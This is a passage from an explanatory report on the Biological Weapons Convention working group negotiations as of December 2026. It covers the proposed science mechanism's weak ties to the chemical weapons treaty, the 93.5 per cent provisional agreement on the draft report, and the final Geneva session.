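The proposed mechanism is weakest in its links to the CWC. Negotiators have drawn on the CWC's experience, and in August 2025 the chair based his proposal for the mechanism's reporting powers on the OPCW's advisory board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). But the October 2025 terms of reference do not name the OPCW or provide for joint studies, though OPCW experts could attend meetings with the chairperson's written approval. In February 2026 delegates disagreed about whether to list the international bodies the mechanism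 might work with, and whether observers from such bodies had to be citizens of BWC states parties. Without a regular arrangement, toxins could still be overlooked under both treaties, as Kelle feared in 2011.

### The negotiations as of 7 December 2026

By the end of the August session, negotiators had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, which covers verification, cooperation and other subjects as well as science. According to the closing transcript published by the United Nations, this figure combines text agreed in formal meetings with text agreed only in informal talks. The difference matters because, on the first day of the session, some delegations had refused to confirm wording they had accepted informally. The percentage also does not reflect how difficult the remaining text is to agree. The points still open included the role of consensus and the powers of the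 annual meeting.

Diplomats made each formal agreement *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they would later accept the full report, so no state is bound by any part if the report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic, but warned that without an agreement the process could collapse and leave them further back than in 2022.

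The Working Group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called for urgent action to strengthen controls on biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The session was due to run until 11 December, and the annual meeting of states parties from 14 to 16 December. No outcome was known on the opening day. Even if the group adopts its report, the mechanism will not exist until states parties approve it at the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, or at an earlier special conference if they call one.
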